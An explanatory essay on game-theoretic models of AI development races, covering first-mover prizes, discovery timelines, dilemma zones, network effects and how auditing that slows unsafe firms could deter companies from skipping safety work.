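# How First-Mover Rewards and Short Timelines Push AI Companies to Take Safety Shortcuts

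## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI race is a competition among companies, or sometimes countries, to be the first to build a major new AI capability. Many researchers who study such races think they make the technology more dangerous than it has to be. They argue that the first company to succeed stands to gain much more than later ones, that the capability seems close, and that a company can get there faster by leaving out some of its safety work. In their view, the company accepts the higher chance of a disaster because it expects a rival to win otherwise, even though society, and often the companies themselves, would rather not run the risk.

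"Safety work", as described in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), includes testing a system during development, studying its likely social effects before release, abandoning projects that don't meet a high standard of safety, and delaying a release until the company has established that it poses no risk to the public. These activities take staff, computing power and time that the company could otherwise use to make the system more capable.

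If competition pushes companies into safety shortcuts and they cannot restrain one another, a government may have to identify early which companies are taking shortcuts and slow them to the pace of a company that does all the required safety work.

### Two companies and one decision

Suppose two equally skilled companies, Alder and Birch, are close to reaching the same capability. Finishing first is worth 100 units, and if they finish together they get 50 each. Each still has some months of safety testing to do. A company that skips the testing will beat one that doesn't, but its system then has a 40 percent chance of failing and wiping out everything the company has won. Whoever comes second gets nothing, even if the winner's system later fails.

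If Birch tests, Alder gets 50 by testing too, and an average of 60 by skipping the tests (a 60 percent chance of keeping 100). If Birch skips, Alder gets nothing by testing and 30 by skipping. So whatever Birch does, Alder does better by skipping. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both companies skip and get 30 each, when they would have got 50 each if both had tested.

The outcome depends on the rule that the loser gets nothing. If a careful company could win the prize whenever its reckless rival failed, testing against a rival that skips would be worth 40, more than the 30 from also skipping, and one of the two companies would have a reason to stay careful.

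Game theorists call the numbers in this story *payoffs*. A payoff is what a company gets, on average, from a given combination of choices. A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other company does. A *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, is a combination in which every company is making its best response, so no company gains by changing its choice alone. A *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which taking shortcuts is each company's best response whatever its rival does, but both companies would be better off if neither took them.

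Now raise the chance of failure from 40 to 60 percent and leave everything else alone.

| Alder's average payoff | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | 50 | 0 |
| Alder skips, 40 percent risk | 60 | 30 |
| Alder skips, 60 percent risk | 40 | 20 |

At the higher risk, Alder does best to test if Birch tests, since 50 beats 40, but still does best to skip if Birch skips. The game now has two equilibria, one with both companies testing and one with both skipping. This makes it a *coordination problem* (the textbook version is the "stag hunt"), in which each company would test if it could count on the other to do the same.

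If Alder thinks Birch will test with probability q, testing is worth 50q to Alder and skipping is worth 40q + 20(1 − q), so testing is the better choice only if q is above two thirds. If Alder thought Birch equally likely to test or skip, it would skip, because skipping is worth 30 on average and testing only 25. Game theorists call the choice that does better against such a rival *risk-dominant*. In models where companies copy whoever is doing well, they tend to settle on the risk-dominant choice. Two companies can therefore both prefer safety and know that it is an equilibrium, yet still end up taking shortcuts.

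The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine, because even a company that fully trusts its rival gains by cheating. In a coordination problem, reliable assurance that the rival will cooperate can be enough. Askell and colleagues point out that every change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. They add that one-off games like the one above probably make the outlook too gloomy, because companies in a real race make many decisions and can therefore build trust early and respond to a rival's shortcut with one of their own.

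Which game AI companies play may depend on the size of the risk, as it does for Alder and Birch. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same split in a much fuller model of two firms. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going on, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival; when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The paper opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed, and added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down provided its rivals did. But the exchange fits a prisoner's dilemma about as well, because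 in both games every company prefers a general pause to a general race. The games differ in whether a company would keep pausing if it could pull ahead of rivals who had stopped, and the remarks do not settle that.

### Measuring a race

Most of the vocabulary comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which treats development as a series of steps. The *first-mover prize*, B, is what a company gains, on top of its ordinary income along the way, by completing the last step before anyone else. The *discovery timeline*, W, is the number of steps that a company working safely needs. When W is small, the prize can outweigh all the income a careful company would collect before reaching it.

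A company takes a *safety shortcut* when it skips or shortens safety work to move faster or save money. The *speed advantage*, s, is how many times faster a company moves when it takes shortcuts. Han and colleagues set the *safe speed* at 1 and mostly use s = 1.5, so a company that always takes shortcuts needs about 67 rounds to finish a race that takes a safe company 100. The *disaster probability*, p_r, is the chance that a company that always takes shortcuts causes a disaster. A company that takes them half the time has half that chance. The *dilemma zone*, as Han and colleagues call it, is the range of p_r in which all companies would be better off safe but competition makes them unsafe.

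The reward for being first is the least certain of these quantities. Askell and colleagues list reasons to expect one: a leader can patent its work or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers first. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the regulations are clear, and some business scholars hold that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no end point, in which case the reward goes to whoever stays ahead. Askell and colleagues concede all this and describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

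*Private risk* is the risk of a disaster that harms only the company that took the shortcut. Participants faced this kind of risk in Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where an unsafe choice raised a participant's own chance of a setback but not the opponent's. *Shared risk* falls on rivals too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a disaster ends every firm's profits. Sharing the risk gives each company something to fear from the others, but a company weighing its own shortcut still leaves out its rivals' losses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this by having each lab take account of only part of the danger that its speed adds.

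*External harm* is damage to people outside the companies that the companies do not pay for. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Suppose that a failure by Alder would cost the public 500. Alder would not pay that cost, so it would leave it out of its decisions whether or not it had to compete with Birch. Competition is therefore only one source of excessive risk, since a monopolist can also take more risk than society would choose.

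Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, AI-specific regulation was scarce when they wrote, and the damage from a large accident could exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

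Some models follow danger through time and need a *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Small rates add up. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. (Economists who write about patents use the same term for the chance of making a discovery.)

### From patent races to AI races

The idea is older than the AI industry. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay for research to finish sooner, though none can be sure when it will finish, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. As more firms compete, each spends less, but the discovery arrives sooner. Together the firms spend more than is good for them, because each ignores how its effort lowers the others' chances, and too many firms enter. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market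 Structure*, compared this model with a later one in which firms pay for research as they go, and showed that in both a bigger prize leads every firm to put in more effort.

Vickers also remarked that such models are not really races, because past effort has no influence on who is ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues had dealt with that in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) by letting firms build up experience. In the versions of their model where a follower can overtake, firms compete hard while they are nearly level and drop out once a rival is far enough ahead. In all of this work, the worst result of racing is wasted money, and the invention itself does no harm.

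*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk of disaster. It was first a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 0.3 chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a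 disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because all n teams then choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But disaster also becomes more likely by the same small amount in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that is 1 or more.

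With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams settle on 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. A larger μ, which makes skill count for more relative to corner-cutting, also lowers the chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by the effect of information. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader needs to cut safety only enough to stay ahead of the second-place team, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e. Close races become very dangerous, and for two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

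The model supports half of the claim, that a team that badly wants to win will trade safety for speed. It doesn't cover timelines. Each team chooses once, earns nothing during the race, and can't see a rival slow down and respond to it. Han and colleagues added a timeline some years later, and Fudenberg and Koh added the ability to watch rivals and respond.

### What could count as evidence

Han and colleagues turned to modelling because data on the AI race were hard to get. As late as July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han wrote that direct empirical evidence was limited. The case therefore has to draw on several kinds of evidence, none sufficient alone.

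Formal models can show that a large prize and a short timeline are enough to produce shortcuts, and at what values they stop being enough. The values themselves have to come from outside the models. Gan, for instance, takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's worked example and presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates.

In an experiment, the researcher knows the payoffs and can change one at a time. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the rules of competition fixed and varied only the maximum private risk, at 10, 60 or 90 percent. This design can isolate the effect of risk on the participants, but it cannot measure the effect of a larger prize. The participants were also volunteers playing for modest sums, which is quite different from the situation of a board of directors.

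Market and scientific records document the behavior of people who had something real to gain or lose. They can show whether pioneers keep their advantage and whether people who fear losing a race do worse work, but they mostly cover fields other than AI, so their relevance depends heavily on how similar those fields are to AI. The conduct of AI companies is closest to the claim and the hardest to interpret. A company that shortens its testing after a rival's launch may be reacting to the rival or may have decided that the tests were unnecessary, and outsiders seldom learn which. Reporting laws bear on the claim about government, specifically whether officials could learn of a shortcut in time to slow the company down.

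## Why a large prize and a short race favour shortcuts

Han and colleagues' model is mainly about time. It can isolate the effect of a short timeline because one can change only the number of rounds of work that remain and keep the firms, the prize and the risk the same.

### How the model works

Two firms develop AI over a series of rounds. In each round they earn b in total from selling the products they have so far, split in proportion to their speed. A firm that does its safety work pays c for it each round and needs W rounds to finish. A firm that skips the work pays nothing and finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins the prize B, and firms that finish together share it. With probability p_r, a firm that takes shortcuts throughout loses everything it has earned.

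In most of their examples, Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5 and B at 10,000. Take a race of 100 rounds. If both firms are safe, each gets 2 from the market in every round and spends 1 of it on safety. Each also gets half the prize at the end, which is 5,000, or 50 for each of the 100 rounds. An unsafe firm with a safe rival sells more (2.4 a round) and wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which comes to 150 a round if no disaster strikes. The model compares firms by these averages per round. If nobody detects the shortcuts, they are:

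| Average payoff per round | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 152.4(1 − p_r) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) = 77(1 − p_r) |

Under a third strategy, *copying*, a firm does its safety work in the first round and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round. Game theorists call this "tit for tat", and it is good at sustaining cooperation in games that players repeat many times. A copying firm behaves exactly like an always-safe one against a safe rival. If the rival is unsafe, the copying firm loses the first round and then keeps pace, but that one loss is enough to lose the whole prize.

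Han and colleagues model a population of 100 firms that race in pairs and copy each other's strategies rather than work out which is best. Now and then, one firm compares its payoff, f_A, with another firm's payoff, f_B, and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where β sets how strongly payoffs guide the choice. At β = 0.1, a firm that earns 10 less than the other switches 73 percent of the time, and a firm that earns the same switches half the time.

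Very rarely, a firm tries a new strategy at random. That strategy either dies out or takes over the population before the next experiment, so nearly all the time every firm is doing the same thing. Their long-run behaviour depends on which takeovers are easier. In a large population, safety replaces shortcuts more easily than the reverse when safety is risk-dominant.

### The thresholds in a short race

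When the race is short, the prize is so much larger than everything else in the table that the other terms hardly matter. Two safe firms then get B/(2W) each and two unsafe firms get (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) each. Dividing both by B/(2W) leaves 1 against (1 − p_r)s, so both firms do better with safety when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For imitation, add up what each strategy earns against the two kinds of rival, which count equally. Safety earns B/(2W) against a safe rival and practically nothing against an unsafe one. Shortcuts earn (1 − p_r)sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one, which makes (1 − p_r)3sB/(2W) in all. Safety is therefore risk-dominant only when

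p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and the dilemma zone lies between them. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that firms come to choose safety by imitating one another, without outside help. Below 0.33, firms take shortcuts and are better off, because they gain more from the time saved than they lose in the occasional disaster. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn that a regulator who enforced safety there would make things worse.

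The simulations match the formulas' predictions. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an early draft of the same work, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a 100-round race at two levels of risk. The always-unsafe strategy dominated the population 81 percent of the time when the probability of disaster was 0.75, just inside the dilemma zone, but disappeared when it was 0.9.

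The dilemma zone contains both of the games that Alder and Birch played, and the same payoffs give the level of risk that separates them. Against a safe rival, taking shortcuts is the better choice if (1 − p_r)sB/W is more than B/(2W), which is true when p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 when s is 1.5. Against an unsafe rival, it is the better choice at almost any risk, because a safe firm would get next to nothing. So from 0.33 to 0.67 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each takes shortcuts whatever it expects the other to do. From 0.67 upwards there are two equilibria, one in which both firms are safe and one in which both are unsafe. Up to 0.78 imitation still leads to the unsafe one, but firms that could count on each other would both choose safety.

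The prisoner's dilemma takes up three quarters of the dilemma zone whatever the value of s, so in most of the zone assurances between companies would not be enough, and someone would have to change the payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han find a similar shift in a simplified version of their experimental game. Taking shortcuts is an equilibrium when the maximum private risk is 10 or 60 percent, but at 90 percent the only equilibrium is for firms to start safe and copy each other.

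The same formulas give the thresholds for other speed advantages:

| Speed advantage s | Safety is better for both firms above | Shortcuts pay whatever the rival does below | Imitation leads to safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

A larger speed advantage makes firms take shortcuts at higher levels of risk. It also narrows the dilemma zone, where each firm wants to take shortcuts but both would be better off if neither did. The zone is widest when the advantage is small. If shortcuts make a firm only 10 percent faster, the two firms together gain very little from taking them, but a firm that is 10 percent faster than its rival still wins the entire prize.

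### How the prize and the timeline work together

Neither B nor W appears in these thresholds. In a short race, doubling the prize does not make shortcuts more attractive, because it also doubles what the firm loses in a disaster.

The size of the prize matters only relative to the income earned along the way. A race counts as short if the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the income per round, b. With B at 10,000 and b at 4, the two are equal at W = 2,500. A prize ten times as large would move that point to 25,000 rounds, so for an always-safe or always-unsafe firm, a bigger prize has the same effect as a proportionally shorter timeline.

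The change from a short race to a long one is gradual. The next table gives the thresholds that follow from the full payoffs, interim income included, if nobody detects the shortcuts. (Han and colleagues publish the formulas; the figures are a calculation from them.)

| Rounds W | Prize per round B/W | Safety is better for both firms above | Always-safe firms displace unsafe ones above | Copying firms displace unsafe ones above |
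|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The length of the race makes a fairly small difference for always-safe firms. Shortening it from a million rounds to a hundred raises their threshold from 0.64 to 0.78, while the threshold for copying firms rises from 0.25 to 0.77. In this model, a short timeline has its effect mostly by making it useless for a firm to answer a rival's shortcut with its own. In a long race, a copying firm that meets an unsafe rival loses one round's income and then matches the rival for the remaining rounds. When the prize is close, it never makes up the lost round.

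In the early draft, at a disaster probability of 0.75, the always-unsafe strategy prevailed in the population 81 percent of the time in the short race. In a race of a million rounds, it prevailed only 13 or 20 percent of the time, depending on the chance of detection.

Firms act on the timeline they believe in, even if it is wrong. Han and colleagues noted in the draft that advertising artificial general intelligence as about to arrive might speed up the race and reduce safety precautions. In the abstract of the published version, they cite the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that a belief can become real through its consequences. A shared belief that there is a race may be enough to create one. Relying on beliefs makes the model harder to test, since an outside observer would need to know what the companies expect, and their public forecasts may also serve to attract investors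 and staff.

### When the race is long

In a very long race, the prize stops mattering and the firms' payoffs depend on their interim income. Safe strategies then spread over a wider range of risks. With a million rounds and no detection, copying firms take over at any disaster probability above 0.25, although two unsafe firms would earn more than two safe ones up to 0.5. Between these two probabilities, the firms are more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest that a government should encourage them to take more risks.

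There are reasons not to rely on this result. Speed doesn't affect the firms' joint payoffs in a long race, so shortcuts gain them only the money they save on safety. In the standard example, safety work costs each firm half its income (1 out of 2). If it cost only 0.1, safety would be better for both firms at any disaster probability above 0.05, and there would be hardly any risk-taking to encourage.

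The payoff for copying firms is also generous. Against an unsafe rival, a copying firm takes shortcuts in every round except the first, yet the published payoff includes no chance that it suffers a disaster. This would make sense if only the winner's system could fail. But if a copying firm ran the same risk as the rival it copies, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the point where safety becomes better for both, and the excess caution would disappear. Han and colleagues get the same 0.5 in a variant where an unsafe firm's disaster also wipes out its rival. None of this affects the short race, where a copying firm with an unsafe rival has already lost nearly everything.

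### More competitors, and unequal ones

With more than two firms, the dilemma zone grows. If N firms compete, safety is still better for all of them above 1 − 1/s, because all of them share the prize either way. But a safe firm can now hope for only 1/N of the prize, while a single unsafe firm among safe ones still takes all of it. The risk above which imitation leads to safety becomes

1 − 1/(N·H_N·s),

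where H_N stands for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For two firms N·H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. With s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 for two firms to 0.88 for three, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. Han and colleagues give the intuitive reason: the larger the group, the likelier it is to include at least one unsafe firm, and that firm wins.

The part of the zone that is a prisoner's dilemma also grows. By the same calculation, a firm whose rivals are all safe gains from shortcuts if the disaster probability p_r is below 1 − 1/(Ns), which is 0.87 for five firms. A probability of 0.8 would keep two firms safe but not five.

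All these firms are equally matched, and each is equally likely to meet any rival. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. It places up to about a thousand firms on a network, where each firm races against and copies only its neighbours. A firm's payoff is the total from all its races. The paper leaves the copying strategy for later work, so every firm is either always safe or always unsafe.

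The results barely changed when every firm had the same number of neighbours, whether four or eight, but they changed considerably on networks where most firms had few links and a few hubs had very many. On those networks, safe behaviour persisted at much lower levels of risk in a short race, and the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. The effect was strongest where a firm's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other.

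The likely reason is that large firms have more to lose from setting a bad example. Suppose p_r is 0.5 and the race is short. A hub with 20 links earns about 50 from each race between safe firms, or 1,000 in all. If it turns unsafe, it earns 75 from each safe neighbour at first, but its neighbours see its success and copy it. Once they are all unsafe, the hub earns only 37.5 a race, or 750 in all. A small firm with four links can earn at most 300 by taking shortcuts among safe rivals. That is far less than the 1,000 a safe hub earns, so the small firm tends to copy the hub.

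Another result fits this explanation. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's payoff by its number of links, the benefit of the unequal network almost disappeared. The small firm, with 75 per race, then looks more successful than the hub, with 50. The protection therefore depends on firms imitating the biggest firm, even if a smaller one earns more per race.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some firms permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone, making the best-connected firms safe sharply reduced shortcuts across the whole network, and adding less-connected firms helped progressively less. In the low-risk zone, where shortcuts benefit the firms, speed fell more gradually. They conclude that a regulator unsure of the risk could do a lot of good and little harm by concentrating on a few influential developers. The same policy could do more harm in a long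 race, where making only the best-connected firm permanently safe was usually enough to make every firm safe, even when the firms would have earned more from taking risks.

It is not clear how far any of this applies to the leading AI companies. There are only a handful of them and each competes with most of the others, so they probably resemble the model with five equal firms more than a network of a thousand with a few hubs.

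### Which assumptions matter most

The innovation zone, in which shortcuts are good for everyone, exists because the model averages payoffs over rounds. Two unsafe firms win the same prize as two safe ones in two thirds of the time, so their average payoff is one and a half times as large. Averaging is reasonable if a similar race starts as soon as one ends, or if every month of delay is very harmful. If only the total payoff matters, s disappears from the formulas and there is no innovation zone. The dilemma zone then runs from a risk of 0 to 0.67, with a prisoner's dilemma up to 0.5 and a coordination problem above that. Alder and Birch raced under these rules, so they faced a prisoner's dilemma at a 40 percent risk and a coordination problem at 60 percent.

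"Everyone" also means only the firms, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race, which leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose each disaster causes the public a loss of k times what the firm stood to win. Safety is then better for firms and public together when p_r is above (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k). With s at 1.5, that threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if the public loses as much as the firm, and to 0.03 if it loses ten times as much. If the public also gains from a success, the threshold moves part of the way back. The firms ignore the public's losses, so they still take shortcuts until p_r reaches 0.78.

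In the original model, the dilemma zone starts at a disaster probability of 33 percent, so it seems to concern only extremely dangerous projects, and a government would leave the firms alone at 5 percent. If the external harm is ten times the firm's own loss, a 5 percent risk is already too high for society, but the firms would still take it. Competition is not the main cause at such a low risk, because a single firm with no rivals would take the shortcuts too.

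The assumption that risk is private has some support. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people and AI systems affect each other's behaviour, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the worst dangers of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. They say a country is less exposed to accidents with its own nuclear weapons. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues had instead assumed that a disaster hits every team equally.

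Han and colleagues tried a mixture of the two, in which a disaster also takes a fraction of the safe rival's payoff, and found little difference in a short race. This is unsurprising, because a safe firm with an unsafe rival has only 0.6 a round to lose. But two unsafe firms still do not endanger each other in this variant, and shared risk could be expected to matter most between them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes much further by assuming that a catastrophe hits every player equally, and finds that it then no longer deters any of them from racing, however large it is.

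Real companies also plan ahead, whereas the firms in the model only imitate. This makes no difference at risks between 0.33 and 0.67, which cover most of the dilemma zone. In that range, a firm does better by taking shortcuts whatever its rival does, so calculating its best strategy would lead it to the same choice as imitation. The difference matters more above 0.67, where firms with foresight might agree on the safe equilibrium, or might stay in the unsafe one at risks so high that imitators would have left it.

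Planning ahead doesn't remove the problem in richer models either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms plan ahead while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In one equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other both pause as long as their systems are not too far ahead of that research, and both race if their systems get too far ahead. If a further condition on how firms discount the future holds, racing forever is the only equilibrium outcome for two firms that start level with each other and with the safety research. More patient firms are more inclined to pause. Gan also models labs that plan ahead, and divides their incentive to race into impatience, the danger to others that each lab ignores, and the contest for the prize. In Han and colleagues' short race, nearly all of the incentive comes from the contest.

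The most doubtful assumption may be that the winner takes everything. Several companies can do well at the same time if they specialise or charge different prices. The 2026 review by Han and colleagues gives the coexistence of open and proprietary AI models as an example. It also criticises existing race models, including the lead author's own, for leaving out users, who may stop buying from a company they no longer trust. If the runner-up kept a good share of the prize, a careful firm would lose less by coming second, and the threshold for safety would fall.

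### Why being caught changes little in a short race

The model includes a simple form of policing, in which an unsafe firm is caught each round with some probability (the detection rate) and customers then refuse its products for that round. In a short race, this has practically no effect on what firms do. An unsafe firm with a safe rival earns 2.4 a round from its products and 150 a round from the prize. Even if it were caught every round, it would lose less than 2 percent of its payoff and still finish first.

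A longer punishment doesn't help. When Han and colleagues extended the loss of income to many later rounds, the thresholds for the short race did not change, because the firm still kept its chance at the prize. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that repeated detection might delay the whole race, for instance by damaging trust in AI.

In a long race the same penalty is powerful because interim income is nearly all that a firm has. If unsafe firms have a 50 percent chance of being detected in each round, always-safe firms displace them at every level of risk. This can lower firms' payoffs. At a disaster probability of 10 percent, two unsafe firms would each earn 1.8 per round without monitoring, while the two safe firms that replace them each earn 1. Han and colleagues find that, where the risk is high, an intermediate detection rate gives firms the highest average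 payoff.

So the penalty fails in the short race, where the pressure to take shortcuts is strongest, though it works where it is least needed. To change a firm's choice in the short race, a regulator has to put the prize at risk, for example by slowing down a firm caught taking shortcuts so that it no longer finishes first.

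## How early an unsafe firm must be caught and how far it must be slowed

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds such a penalty to the race model. It keeps Han and colleagues' pairs of competing firms and gives each firm an auditor. If the auditor catches the firm taking shortcuts, the auditor slows it down, and the firm may lose the prize as a result. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) uses the same model, with new vocabulary and more checks on its assumptions.

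### The slowdown factor

The auditor catches an unsafe firm with probability q, the detection rate. A caught firm may then move at only a fraction φ of the safe speed. Bova et al. give it a chance of φ/(1 + φ) of still beating a safe rival, instead of following the rest of the race step by step.

At φ = 1, the caught firm slows to the speed of a safe one and wins half the time. At φ = 0.5, it moves at half the safe speed and wins one race in three. At φ = 0, it has to stop, so the safe firm always wins. A caught firm no longer risks a disaster, because p_r applies only to firms the auditor has missed.

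Bova et al. use φ = 0.5 for their main results, which slows a firm caught being unsafe to half speed. They expect auditors to miss many unsafe firms, and a harsher slowdown still deters firms when detection rates are low. But they think a complete stop (φ = 0) is unrealistic, because governments have rarely managed to shut a powerful company out of a market where it is well established. Their example is Microsoft, which lost antitrust cases and still operates in the same markets. Half speed is a compromise. A regulator might achieve it by making the firm follow past and present safety guidance and pass extra security checks. Bova et al. would keep a complete stop for truly reckless conduct.

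### How often the auditor must succeed

This example uses a speed advantage of 1.5, a disaster probability of 0.6 and a prize worth 100 a round, large enough that the firms' other income and costs don't matter. Without an auditor, the payoffs per round are the same as in Alder and Birch's first game, a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gets 50 if both are safe and 30 if both take shortcuts, while an unsafe firm with a safe rival gets 60.

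Suppose that an auditor catches half of all unsafe firms and holds them to half the safe speed. If Birch is safe and Alder takes shortcuts, Alder gets 60 if it escapes the auditor and 33 if it is caught. That averages 47, which is less than the 50 Alder would get by being safe. If Birch takes shortcuts, Alder gets 33 by being safe and 22.5 by taking shortcuts too. Alder now does better by being safe in both cases.

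In general, each firm gets the following share of the prize per round:

| Share of B/W | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | q/(1 + φ) |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)s(1 − q) + qφ/(1 + φ) | (1 − p_r)s(1 − q²)/2 |

Imitation favours safety when the top row adds up to more than the bottom row. The table below gives the detection rates at which this happens for s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6. These figures are calculated from the model and do not appear in Bova et al.

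| Slowdown factor φ | Caught firm's chance against a safe rival | Imitation favours safety above | Shortcuts stop paying against a safe rival above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.53 | never |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The calculation assumes that an uncaught firm keeps its full speed advantage, that two caught firms earn nothing, and that costs are negligible. The first assumption corrects an error in both versions of the paper, whose payoff tables omit s for an unsafe firm with a safe rival. With s restored, as in Han and colleagues' table, the formula gives their threshold of 0.78 when there is no detection; without it, the threshold would be 0.71. Both versions also reverse the condition for safety, requiring the chance of avoiding disaster to be above 1/(3s) when it should be below. The second assumption follows a footnote, but the printed table gives two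 caught firms a small payoff, which would raise the required rates to 0.63 at φ = 1 and 0.41 at φ = 0.5.

The last column shows a weakness in the mildest penalty, φ = 1. Against a safe rival, a caught firm gets 50 on average, the same as if it had been safe all along, and a firm that escapes gets 60. A firm therefore loses nothing by trying the shortcut, however good the auditor is. Imitation still favours safety above 0.53, but only because unsafe firms do so badly against each other. A firm that planned ahead and expected its rival to be safe would take the shortcut. Bova et al. mention that equilibria with one safe firm and one unsafe firm can occur, but set them aside because their imitation process never settles on them.

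At φ = 0.5 this gap closes. Shortcuts stop being worthwhile at a detection rate of about 0.38 whether or not the rival is safe, so planners and imitators change their behaviour at almost the same detection rate. Since leading AI companies surely do some planning, this is a better argument for slowing unsafe firms below the safe speed than any Bova et al. give.

### The deadline for detection

The detection rate in this model covers only whether an auditor catches a firm, not when. A caught firm's chances are the same whether it was one step into the race or one step from the end. In a real race, timing would matter a great deal, because an unsafe firm builds up a lead until someone slows it down.

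Some simple arithmetic can illustrate this. Suppose that the auditor catches the unsafe firm at time t. A safe firm finishes at time W, and by then the unsafe firm has completed st + φ(W − t) steps. The safe firm can still draw level only if this is no more than W, which means that the auditor has to act by

t = W(1 − φ)/(s − φ).

With s = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, the deadline is half of W. At φ = 1, the deadline is zero, because a firm that drops back to the safe speed keeps any lead it has gained. The next table gives the deadlines for a long and a short race.

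| Slowdown factor φ | Deadline if safe development takes 24 months | Deadline if it takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none is early enough | none is early enough |
| 0.75 | 8 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 0 | 16 months, when the unsafe firm would finish | 4 months, when the unsafe firm would finish |

A shorter race makes the deadline earlier in proportion, and a larger speed advantage also makes it earlier. If shortcuts made a firm three times as fast, an auditor who could only halve its speed would have to catch it in the first fifth of W.

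This arithmetic supports the model's figures for φ = 0.5 fairly well. If the auditor is equally likely to catch the firm at any point before it finishes, one detection in four comes too late, and Bova et al. assume that a caught firm wins one race in three. At φ = 1, however, they give the caught firm an even chance of winning, whereas by the arithmetic it always wins. Detection might even benefit the firm, since it would keep its lead and no longer risk a disaster. The detection rate of 0.53 for φ = 1 is therefore probably too optimistic.

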